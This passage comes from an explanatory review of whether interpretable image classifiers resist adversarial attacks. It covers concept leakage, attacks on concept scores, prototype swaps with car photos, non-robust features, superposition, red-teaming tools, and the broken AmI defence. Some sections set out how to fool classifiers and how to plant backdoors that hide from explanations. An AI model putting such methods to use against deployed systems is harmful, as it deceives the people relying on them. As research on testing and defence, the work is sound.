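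*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* found the same pattern on the knee X-rays, using models with a single concept each. Models given the true value of their concept had typical errors of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models, which predicted the concept from the X-ray, had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, lower than the true value of the concept alone would allow. Sequentially trained models had errors close to those of the models given the true value.

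The same paper used heat maps to check which pixels each detector relied on. The detector for wing pattern responded to the whole bird, and the one for leg colour did not respond to the leg. The paper concedes that the heat maps may be wrong. If they are right, an attacker can use many more pixels to influence a detector. In the toy model, a detector that used only the 1% of pixel values showing a leg, with weights of the same size, would shift by at most 0.047 instead of 4.7. A real detector would probably need larger weights to compensate for using fewer pixels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) also warns that detectors relying on parts of the picture outside the concept's location are less robust to changes there.

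Leakage can also make the label easier to attack. Suppose a cat gets probabilities of 0.96 for fur and 0.94 for tail, a dog gets the reverse, and the class head chooses the label based on which is larger. In the toy model, pushing the fur probability below 0.5 takes a shift of 3.2 in its score and a budget of more than 5/255. Swapping the two probabilities takes a shift of only 0.43 in each score, which an attacker can achieve with about 1/255. The label changes from "cat" to "dog", but the concept list still reads "fur: yes, tail: yes", so neither a rule about fur and tails nor a person reading the list would detect a problem.

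Havasi and colleagues trained one bird model jointly on concepts and species, with very little weight on the concepts. It named the right species for 82.1% of pictures but got all 112 concepts right for only 0.1%. To fix this, they passed the class head only a yes or a no for each concept. A plain version of this got every concept right for 68.0% of pictures and the species right for 79.5%. When each detector also received the concepts already predicted, the model got every concept right for 81.4% and the species right for 81.7%. With yes-or-no concepts, tiny shifts in the concept scores should be of little use to an attacker, although Havasi and colleagues did not test this with attacks. Mahinpei and colleagues caution that even yes-or-no concepts can leak information if there are enough of them.

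More recent work has tried to measure leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines it as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best possible accuracy from the true concepts. By that definition, the digit model leaks 19 percentage points. *Measuring What Matters* instead compares how much information the predicted concepts carry about the class with how much the true concepts carry. The excess was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) had already warned that these richer representations tend to leak more. A third design tested in *Measuring What Matters* leaked even more, and a fourth scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the class from the picture and not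 from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that the concepts determine the label.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a more direct test. It shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they are unrelated to the picture or its class, and retrains the model. If the model still classifies well, the information must be getting through some other way. In the paper's tests, a method that does without human concept labels leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage. Leakage is therefore common but avoidable. However, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some designs give the class head extra information alongside the concepts, and that removing this leakage can substantially reduce accuracy.

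### An attack on the scores themselves

*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes attacks computed on the picture from attacks computed on the concept scores. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, studies the second kind, using a model that scores 312 concepts to tell 15 bird species apart. With a linear class head, the smallest change in the concept scores that lets another species overtake the top one is the top species' lead divided by the length of the difference between the two species' weight vectors. If the lead is 2 and that length is 4, the concept scores have to move a distance of 0.5.

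Sridhar reports an average distance of 0.46 for an ordinary bottleneck model. A defence called SPECTRA adds a term to the training loss that rewards larger distances. According to the paper's summary, SPECTRA raises the distance to over 4,200 and keeps accuracy within 2.2% of the original.

That distance is impossible. Each of the 312 scores lies between 0 and 1, so no two sets of scores can be further apart than √312, or about 17.7. Replacing a picture's scores with those of a picture that the model labels as a different species changes the label. The smallest change that does so therefore cannot exceed 17.7 for any picture, unless the model gives every picture the same label. The results table calls the distance "relative", but the paper never states what it is relative to.

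The method of calculation may be to blame. Sridhar's main procedure looks for a change that puts a new species just ahead of the 14 others, with those 14 exactly tied, rather than the smallest change that puts a new species in front. The resulting point can lie far outside the range of possible scores, and training can push it further away without making the model any harder to fool.

The small accuracy loss and the distance of over 4,200 also come from different settings. In the model with that distance, accuracy fell from 72.2% to 61.6%. The small loss comes from a weaker setting, where accuracy was 70.2% and the distance was 14.3. Even 14.3 is hard to believe, since it equals the effect of completely reversing about 204 of the 312 concepts.

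An attacker who alters a photograph also cannot set the concept scores directly. Sridhar proves that the change to the picture must be at least as large as the change to the scores divided by L, an upper limit on how fast the scores can change with the pixels. This gives protection only if L is small. Sridhar does not measure L, and the new training term acts on the class head, so it does not make the detectors less sensitive. The paper shows attacks on actual pixels for only two example pictures, which fooled the ordinary model but not the defended one.

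The figure for the undefended model is more believable, and any error in the calculation would make it too high. A distance of 0.46 spread evenly over 312 scores changes each score by about 0.026. That is enough to change the predicted species but would leave nearly every concept on the same side of 0.5, as in the example with the cat's fur and tail.

### Birds recognised by car parts

Prototype-based classifiers have a similar weakness, because their measure of likeness may differ from a person's. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, demonstrated this on ProtoViT, a classifier that normally uses patches of bird photographs as its prototypes. They replaced each prototype with whatever the network rated as the closest match in a collection of car photographs, then retrained the final layer. The best version still identified 85.7% of birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before.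 In another version, the explanation for one least auklet, a small seabird, matched the bird's eye to a headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

This attack alters the model, not the picture, so it does not measure robust accuracy. But it shows that a prototype can work well without resembling the bird in any way a person would recognise. A person who sees only sensible-looking matches may therefore trust the classifier for the wrong reason.

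Baniecki and Biecek also planted backdoors in PIP-Net, another prototype-based classifier. A backdoor is a hidden rule, added during training, that changes the label when a certain mark appears in the picture. In one skin-lesion model, a small patch in a corner switched the label between benign and malignant for 91% of pictures, while accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed. They also trained the model to keep its explanation from pointing to the patch, which worked in many cases.

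Baniecki and Biecek expect concept bottleneck models to be harder to manipulate in these ways. A bottleneck model learns each concept from labelled examples and does not tie it to the nearest stored patch, so an attacker has no patch to swap for one showing a car. A backdoor should also be easier to notice, because a user can compare an entry such as "irregular border: present" with the picture. They did not test either argument, and they knew of no attempt to plant a backdoor in a bottleneck model. They suggest that an attacker might instead target the automatic methods that some newer models use to choose and label their concepts. A backdoor could also exploit leakage, changing the label through small differences in the scores without altering any entry on the list.

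## The view that robustness and interpretability share a cause

Sinha and colleagues had to rely on adversarial training to protect their concept detectors. Results like this are consistent with the view of researchers who doubt that interpretability produces robustness. Some think that making a network robust makes it easier to understand. Others think that both properties depend on how a network stores its features.

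### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to the photographs as well as the network. They argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people cannot see but do predict the class. Training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label, so the network learns these patterns along with visible features such as fur and tails. An attacker can then reverse the invisible patterns with a tiny change, without altering the fur or tails.

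Their definitions treat a feature f as any function that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. For a choice between two classes, let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Then

- f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero
- f is robustly useful if the average of y · f(x + δ) does not fall below zero even when an attacker picks the worst permitted δ for each picture
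- f is non-robust if it is useful but not robustly useful.

Suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.8 for a fur feature, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. The worst-case average is 0.7, so fur is robustly useful. A faint texture might have an average of 0.3 that an attacker can shift by 0.5. Its worst-case average is −0.2, so under attack it points to the wrong class more than the right one. Both features help classify ordinary pictures, and the usual training loss does not penalize a network for using the texture.

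### Training on labels that look wrong

To show that such patterns exist, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment in five steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training picture, choose a new class, and use projected gradient descent to alter the picture slightly until the network assigns that class.
3. Label the altered picture with the new class, so that a photograph that plainly shows a dog might now have the label "frog".
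4. Train a second network from scratch on only these pictures and labels.
5. Test the second network on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The changes had a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a picture, that is about 2/255 per pixel value. In one version of the experiment, the new classes were random. In another, every class took the label of the next one on the list, so all the cats became "deer" and all the dogs "frog". Ilyas and colleagues also used Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes, and limited the changes there to a length of 3. The table shows the second network's accuracy on ordinary photographs.

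| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be about 10% accurate on CIFAR-10. The second network learned to classify ordinary photographs even though its training set was one a person would consider mislabelled.

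In the random version, the attack may add a faint trace of fur or whiskers while pushing a picture towards "cat", and the second network could learn from that. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy with random labels. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) points out that the shifted version deals with this problem, because its visible features consistently go with the wrong label. A network that relied on them would call every ordinary cat a deer and score close to zero, so the 43.7% must come mostly from patterns that the attack inserted.

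A control experiment supports this reading. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with an adversarially trained network in the first step. That network relies little on non-robust features, so an attack on it should insert few of them. The second network's accuracy with shifted labels dropped to 5.8%.

### Attacks that are only bugs

Some attacks contain no useful pattern. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained ten extra networks on CIFAR-10 and built an attack that pushes one target network towards a wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. With a limit of 8/255 per pixel value, it fooled the target on 98.6% of pictures, about as often as the standard attack. But a freshly trained network gave the altered pictures the attacker's chosen class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

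Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. The second network classified 23.7% of ordinary pictures correctly when trained on images altered by standard attacks, but 2.5% when trained on images altered by his attacks. In the latter case, it had learned from the visible features instead, so it called cats "deer", as they were labelled in its training data. His attacks exploit "bugs", or quirks of a single network, rather than patterns in the data.

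He also built a data set with no fragile patterns. Each picture was entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. With black at −1 and white at +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network was still robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had been trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to change its answer on almost every test picture.

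Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Their point was that removing the bugs will not make a network robust as long as it relies on non-robust features.

The share of each kind depends on the budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked one network and checked whether the altered pictures also changed the average output of four others, trained in the same way from different random starting weights. They counted an attack as a bug if that average hardly changed. By their loosest threshold, 39.6% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were bugs at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. The test may undercount bugs, because networks trained in the same way might share a mistake that has nothing to do with the data. Still, at 8/255, the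 budget most researchers use, the standard attack seems to work almost entirely through patterns that separately trained networks have all learned.

### Fragile parts of visible features

If non-robust features are the main reason classifiers can be fooled, removing them from the training pictures should make classifiers harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to do this. For each training picture, they took another picture at random and altered it until that network's internal features matched those of the original. Ordinary training on the altered pictures gave a network with 48.2% robust accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% after ordinary training on the original pictures and 82.5% after adversarial training.

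The gain disappears under stronger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and let the attack change each pixel value by up to 8/255, the network trained on filtered pictures had 2.0% robust accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had taken a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone are not enough. Crawford and colleagues instead found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features, because the filtered pictures still contained them.

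*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests how a feature can be interpretable but not robust. The feature may respond to a small but highly predictive detail that a person would recognise, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose. Changing a few pixels can then change the feature's value.

This is a problem for concept bottleneck models. A whisker detector is trained on pictures labeled "whiskers" or "no whiskers", and its training loss rewards any pattern that predicts those labels, however fragile. The network has to use concepts such as whiskers to predict "cat", but it can still rely on fragile patterns to detect the whiskers. Training on pictures altered to fool the network discourages this, because in those pictures the fragile patterns predict the wrong label.

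### Why robust networks look more sensible

The gradient of a network's output with respect to the pixels can be displayed as a picture. This picture looks much like static for an ordinary network, but tends to show recognisable parts of the object for an adversarially trained one. Researchers call gradients that show such parts perceptually aligned. Adversarially trained networks also have more internal units that match concepts people can name.

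Ilyas and colleagues explain the gradients with a model in which each class follows a normal distribution. In a version with two measurements, fur averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. A faint texture averages 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. If the two vary independently, the most accurate linear rule weights each measurement by its average for cats divided by its variance, which gives fur a weight of 1 and texture a weight of 40. The rule is right 98.7% of the time, but its gradient points almost entirely along the texture, and moving the average cat by 0.125 reaches the boundary with dogs.

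Now make the weights proportional to the averages, so that fur gets 1 and texture 0.1. Accuracy falls to 84%, but the attacker has to move the average cat by about 1.0, eight times as far. The gradient now points straight from the average dog to the average cat, which is why it would look meaningful to a person. For any such linear rule, the distance from the average cat to the boundary is

‖μ‖ · cos θ,

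where μ is the average cat measured from the midpoint between the classes and θ is the angle between the gradient and μ. The better the gradient lines up with the difference between the classes, the harder the average cat is to misclassify. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training shifts the rule in this direction, away from the measurements that vary least. The loss of accuracy in the example matches what happens to real networks.

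The formula works in both directions, which suggests that training a network to have sensible-looking gradients should make it more robust. Researchers have generally found that networks trained to have heat maps that highlight meaningful parts of the picture are more robust. The link is looser in a deep network than in a linear rule, because a gradient that is sensible at the original photograph may not stay so along the path of the attack.

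Training a network to have better gradients also differs from cleaning up its explanations afterwards. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that make an explanation look sensible hide patterns the network still uses. In their view, if a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of it can be both meaningful to people and accurate.

### Three features in two dimensions

Another proposed cause is crowding. A layer with 20 units produces 20 numbers, so it has room for 20 features that don't affect one another. A network can store more by letting features overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

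The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Give fur, wings and wheels the directions

- fur: (1, 0)
- wings: (−0.5, 0.87)
- wheels: (−0.5, −0.87).

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. To store a picture, the network multiplies each direction by the strength of its feature and adds up the results. To read a feature back, it multiplies the stored point by the feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the two products. A picture with fur at strength 1 and nothing else is stored as (1, 0). The readings are 1 for fur and −0.5 for each of the other two features. The network replaces negative readings with zero, which recovers the original strengths exactly.

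When a picture has both fur and wings at strength 1, the two features interfere and each reads only 0.5. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most pictures and so rarely occur together.

An attacker can create this interference deliberately. Suppose the picture has only fur, and the attacker may change the three strengths by a total Euclidean length of 0.3. Lowering fur alone by 0.3 reduces its reading from 1 to 0.70. Lowering fur by 0.245 and adding 0.122 each of wings and wheels reduces it to 0.63, while the readings for wings and wheels stay at zero. If n features are spread evenly over m dimensions, the attacker can shift a reading √(n/m) times as far as without superposition, which is 1.2 times for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 times for a hundred in twenty. In a network with many layers, the errors from one layer can feed into an attack on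 the next.

### Changing the crowding to see what happens

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this account with toy models based on ones that Elhage and colleagues had published in 2022. Each model compresses 100 features into 20 hidden units and then tries to reconstruct them:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x lists the feature strengths, W holds the weights, b is an adjustable offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Nobody can set the amount of superposition directly, so Gorton and Lewis varied how sparse the features were. They trained 30 models, with each feature present in anywhere from 100% to 10% of inputs. Models trained on sparser features represented more features per dimension.

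Gorton and Lewis then attacked each model by changing its inputs by up to 10% of the length of a typical input. The more superposition a model had, the more the attacks degraded its reconstructions, except that vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, training models on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. These models became more robust and represented fewer features at the same sparsity. In the example they examined closely, features in the ordinary model interfered with each other about twice as much as in the robust one. The robust models were often harder to fool than their level of superposition would predict, so superposition does not fully explain their robustness.

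For real images, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18, a standard photograph classifier, that were adversarially trained with different budgets. Superposition cannot be measured directly in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders to estimate it. These are separate models trained to reconstruct a network's internal activity from a small number of active features. The reconstructions were more accurate for the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. Attacked photographs also activated more of the autoencoders' features than clean ones, with averages of 351 and 126 in the last stage of the network.

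Gorton and Lewis could make ResNet18 more robust and look for less superposition, but they had no way to reduce superposition and see whether robustness improved. They could not think of any reason other than less superposition why robust networks would be easier to rebuild. The account based on non-robust features offers another reason, which is that a network that no longer uses thousands of fragile patterns has less to rebuild, whether or not those patterns interfered with one another.

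In online discussions of the 2022 toy models, critics also objected that a network with more features to store might be easier to fool simply because an attacker has more of them to exploit. Superposition fell in the adversarially trained toy models while the data stayed the same, which partly answers this objection.

Another objection concerned the measure of crowding, which is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. In many networks, doubling a layer's weights would quadruple this measure without changing any labels. A defender replied that scale matters in the toy models because they use the same weights to store and to reconstruct. This justifies the measure for toy models but not for real classifiers.

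The critics also cited evidence that deep, narrow networks resist attacks better than shallow, wide ones, even though narrow layers should have more superposition. Proponents replied that two networks with the same features and the same total number of neurons should have about the same amount of superposition, whatever their shape. Neither side had a way to measure superposition in networks of that size.

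If superposition is the main cause, making a network more robust reduces its capacity, because overlap lets a small network represent as many features as a larger one. Gorton and Lewis also argue that, in the experiment with wrong-looking labels, the attack activates combinations of useful features that happen to interfere, and the second network learns from those combinations. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which account is right.

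### Understandable neurons in networks that can be fooled

Much of the case for superposition came from single neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread this evidence, and he now thinks that most neurons are understandable on their own. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of press coverage, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have.

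Cammarata and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 image classifier. He then trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding improvements that researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn. He judged 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Versions covering a 300-fold range of sizes were also understandable. The neurons in smaller versions stood for broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, and did not mix unrelated things.

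The rest of the recent evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Their co-author Owen Lewis also co-wrote the paper that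 attributes adversarial examples to superposition.

Not everyone accepts the new picture. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need for each word or word fragment to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Someone who understands each of those neurons may still be unable to follow what they do together.

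If Cammarata is right about image networks, and the improved Inception is about as easy to fool as other networks with ordinary training, that would be evidence against the simplest form of the weak claim. Nearly every neuron in the last layer would have a name, yet the network would have no special protection. It would also be evidence against the superposition account, which predicts that a network should become more robust when its neurons stop mixing unrelated things. Attacking the original and the improved Inception with the same attack budget would test this prediction directly.

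Cammarata's findings are less of a problem for the non-robust features account. Cammarata names a neuron mostly by looking at the inputs that activate it strongly. A neuron that responds to cars in every ordinary photograph is correctly named "car", even if it recognises them partly by a faint texture that an attacker can add to a photograph of a dog. The name doesn't describe how the neuron detects cars, which is what its robustness depends on. Attacks also tend to work through many small changes, and Cammarata finds that neurons respond to a wider range of things when they are weakly active. Finding out whether the names still fit under attack would require checking them on altered photographs, as Gulshad and colleagues did with their bird attributes.

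## The view that explanations help people find and repair weaknesses

Some researchers value understandable neurons and other explanations because these help people notice when a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, and then fix the problem. On this view, explanations make a classifier harder to fool only if someone acts on them. An opaque network that people have examined and repaired might therefore be harder to fool than a concept bottleneck model that nobody has checked.

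The work is a loop:

1. Find which features push the classifier towards a class.
2. Ask whether a person would accept each one as a reason for that class.
3. Remove the bad ones by editing or retraining the model.
4. Attack the repaired model, and start again with whatever still fools it.

Finding weaknesses is easiest when the model already lists its concepts. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), six users reviewed the concepts that models had learned for tasks such as telling waterbirds from landbirds, and flagged those that should not matter. The researchers then removed the flagged concepts and retrained the models. The users mostly agreed on which concepts to flag in PIP-Net, the prototype-based classifier, and retraining could work well even where they agreed less.

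### From a strange patch to a traffic light

An opaque network has no list of concepts for people to inspect. Attacks can reveal what it responds to, but most adversarial changes look like noise, so people learn little from them. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) designed attacks that people can describe. They covered one sixteenth of a photograph with a patch that made ResNet50, a standard classifier, give a label of their choice. To design the patch, they adjusted the internal activity of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so the changes affected shapes and objects. Each patch had to work on many photographs of one class and in any position, so it could not depend on the details of a single picture.

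The patches that made the network misclassify bees as flies showed coloured circles, which suggested that the circles caused the error. But the patches might also have worked through a pattern that people can't see. To test this, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, onto a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original picture as a bee with 55% confidence, but it classified the altered one as a fly with 97% confidence. Nobody had designed the photograph to fool a network, so this result supports the explanation based on circles.

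It is less clear how often the trick works. Casper and colleagues tried four of these copy-and-paste attacks, and one, meant to make the network mistake traffic lights for flies, failed. For each attack, they showed only the six pictures out of 50 on which it had the largest effect, and they describe the tests as a proof of concept. They tested the generated patches more thoroughly. They printed ten of the best and photographed each beside nine everyday objects, such as a banana and a toaster. The network's average confidence in the attacker's chosen class was 31%, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. Pasting in a real picture of the chosen class produced an average confidence of only 0.24%.

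### Finding more faults automatically

A person still had to look at the patches and think of a traffic light. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) automated this step. Its method, SNAFUE, generates ten patches and searches 265,457 natural images for those that produce the activity inside the network most similar to that of the patches. It leaves out any image in which the network already detects the attacker's target class, tries the 300 closest matches on 50 photographs, and keeps the ten that work best.

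SNAFUE reproduced all nine copy-and-paste attacks that its developers knew of on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse. Of the 50,000 natural patches it chose, 6.9% produced the attacker's label on at least half of the photographs, compared with 10.4% of patches cut from pictures of the attacker's class. Many of the faults are easy to describe. For example, adding a cat makes the network classify an envelope as a carton, and parallel lines make it apply the label "spatula".

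The method did much worse on unrelated classes. When the goal was to make the classifier label clothing as vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked on at least half of the photographs, although the generated patches usually did. The search may have missed natural objects that would work, or the generated patches may work partly through patterns that no everyday object has. In the second case, people could fix every fault they can describe and still leave most of this weakness in place.

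Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested whether tools like these help people find a known fault. They planted 12 backdoors in a network, including one that made it label pictures containing a fork "cicada". They then showed the output of nine tools to 1,000 people, who had to pick each trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and no single tool raised the average above 50%. None worked in general when the trigger was a visual style, such as wood grain spread over the whole picture. The researchers also tested 16 heat-map methods on pictures that contained a trigger, and most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector. Planted backdoors tend to be unusually strong associations, so real faults may be harder to find.

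### Removing a bad feature

Once a suspicious feature has been found, a person or a program has to judge it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees a photograph beside an altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training data. Most of the experiments replace the person with a second network, trained on data without the misleading pattern. The experiments also include a "random teacher" that accepts or rejects pictures by chance, to check that the improvement comes from good judgement and not just from the extra pictures.

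Repairs of this kind can fix the fault they target. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026), retraining a face classifier on repaired examples raised its accuracy on generated borderline pictures from 93.5% to 100%, without lowering its accuracy on ordinary ones. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) repaired networks that had learned to rely on a planted pattern. Afterward, the networks were about as accurate on pictures without the pattern as on pictures with it. Neither result measures robust accuracy, because an attacker can look for faults that nobody has repaired.

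It can also be hard to tell whether a feature is gone. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), researchers replaced the pixels that showed important concepts, such as the sea and the freight in pictures of ships. The models still gave 96% of the altered pictures their original label. Their internal features still indicated the missing concepts, apparently because the models had inferred them from the rest of the scene. Deleting the sea from the training pictures may therefore not remove the concept from the network.

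### Putting explanations into training

Another approach is to make the explanation part of the training loss. The simplest version adds a penalty for large input gradients:

loss + λ · ‖∇ₓ loss‖².

Suppose a network gives the correct class of a CIFAR-10 picture a probability of 90%, so the loss is about 0.1, and the gradient's 3,072 entries have an average size of 0.02. If the slope stays the same, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the loss by

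(8/255) × 3,072 × 0.02 ≈ 1.9,

which cuts the probability to 13%. If training halves the gradient, the probability only falls to about 35%. The weakness of this method is that the slope may be steeper a short distance away from the original picture.

Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, credit Ross and Doshi-Velez with showing in 2018 that penalties on input gradients can improve robustness. Their own method penalises only the parts of the picture that seem to be bad reasons. It uses LIME, an explanation method that hides different parts of a picture, records how the output changes, and estimates how much each part matters. The method flags a part if any of the following is true:

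- LIME rates it as important, but a reference network does not.
- The output changes steeply with it.
- Its importance varies a lot when the picture changes slightly.

Training then hides the flagged parts, penalises the gradients there, and adds images altered by the one-step attack. The process repeats until the results stabilise. The table shows the robust accuracy that Wang and colleagues report.

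| Test | Baseline | Refined network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one-step attack, budget 0.01 | 54.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, one-step attack, budget 0.03 | 22.0% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, projected gradient descent, budget 0.01 | 44.1% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100, projected gradient descent, budget 0.01 | 23.1% | 42.0% |

The gains are large, but the attacks were fairly weak. Their budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, a third of the usual limit, and the researchers tried only these two attacks. The method also includes adversarial training, and they don't say whether the baseline had any. Without a comparison with adversarial training alone, we can't tell how much the explanations contributed. People also aren't involved in the process, because the reference network decides what is relevant.

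One set of results suggests that part of the gain would disappear under stronger attacks. On photographs with artificial fog, the refined network kept about 57% accuracy against the one-step attack at budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Against projected gradient descent, its accuracy at those budgets was 34%, 7% and 2%. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in networks trained on the one-step attack. The refined network held up much better under other corruptions, such as noise and blur.

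### Searching for broken rules

People can also look for faults by stating what a classifier should never do. Dankworth and Schwalbe propose using their stop-sign rules, which can also check a classifier while it is running, to find training examples. They fit a linear probe to an ordinary trained network for each concept in a rule, such as "red" and "octagonal". They then search for a small change to the picture that makes the network break the rule, rather than one that only changes the label.

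To give the attack a slope to follow, they can multiply probabilities, as Melacci and colleagues do, so that the rule "anything red and octagonal is a stop sign" is broken to the degree

p(red) × p(octagonal) × (1 − p(stop sign)).

If a network gives an ordinary stop sign probabilities of 0.9 for "red", 0.9 for "octagon" and 0.95 for "stop sign", multiplying the first two by one minus the third gives a score of only 0.04. If an attack lowers "stop sign" to 0.1 and leaves the concepts unchanged, the score rises to 0.73. If the attack also lowers "red" to 0.1, the score is only 0.08, because the network no longer detects the red octagon that would imply a stop sign. The search therefore concentrates on cases where the network detects the right concepts but predicts the wrong class.

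Dankworth and Schwalbe prove that the outputs that count as a success for this search are a subset of those that count for an ordinary attack. They call this a smaller search space and expect the resulting examples to be especially useful for training. But the attack still has to search the same pictures, and having fewer successful outcomes could make it harder to find one. They also expect concepts to be easier to attack than the logic connecting them. If so, an attacker would probably change "red" and "stop sign" together, which this rule allows. Retraining could also damage the probes, which depend on the network's internal features staying the same, so Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest freezing the earlier layers or retraining the probes as well.

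### A defence that failed on the twenty-fifth try

In 2018, a defence called Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) used explanations to detect attacks on face recognition. Its developers looked for neurons tied to features that people recognise, such as eyes and noses. For example, they swapped one person's nose for another's and noted which neurons changed, then kept the nose while changing the rest of the face and noted which stayed the same. They made a copy of the network that strengthened these neurons and weakened the others. If the two networks identified a face differently, AmI rejected the picture, on the theory that the original had relied on something other than the face's visible features. Its developers reported that it detected about 90% or more of several kinds of attack.

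Carlini (2019) answered the question in his title, *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, with a one-word abstract, "No." He chose a wrong label at random, altered the picture until the original network gave that label with high confidence, and checked whether the second network gave it too. If it didn't, he tried another label. This worked for every picture, with a median of 25 attempts and the size of the alterations limited to only 0.01, even though he didn't take the defence into account when altering the picture.

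These results are compatible with a high detection rate. If each attempt has the same chance of getting through, a median of 25 attempts means that AmI stops about 97% of them. But this rate gives little protection against an attacker who has a copy of both networks and can keep trying in private, then use only the picture that works. Apart from the strengthening and weakening, the second network has the same weights as the first, so it is unsurprising that they sometimes make the same mistake.

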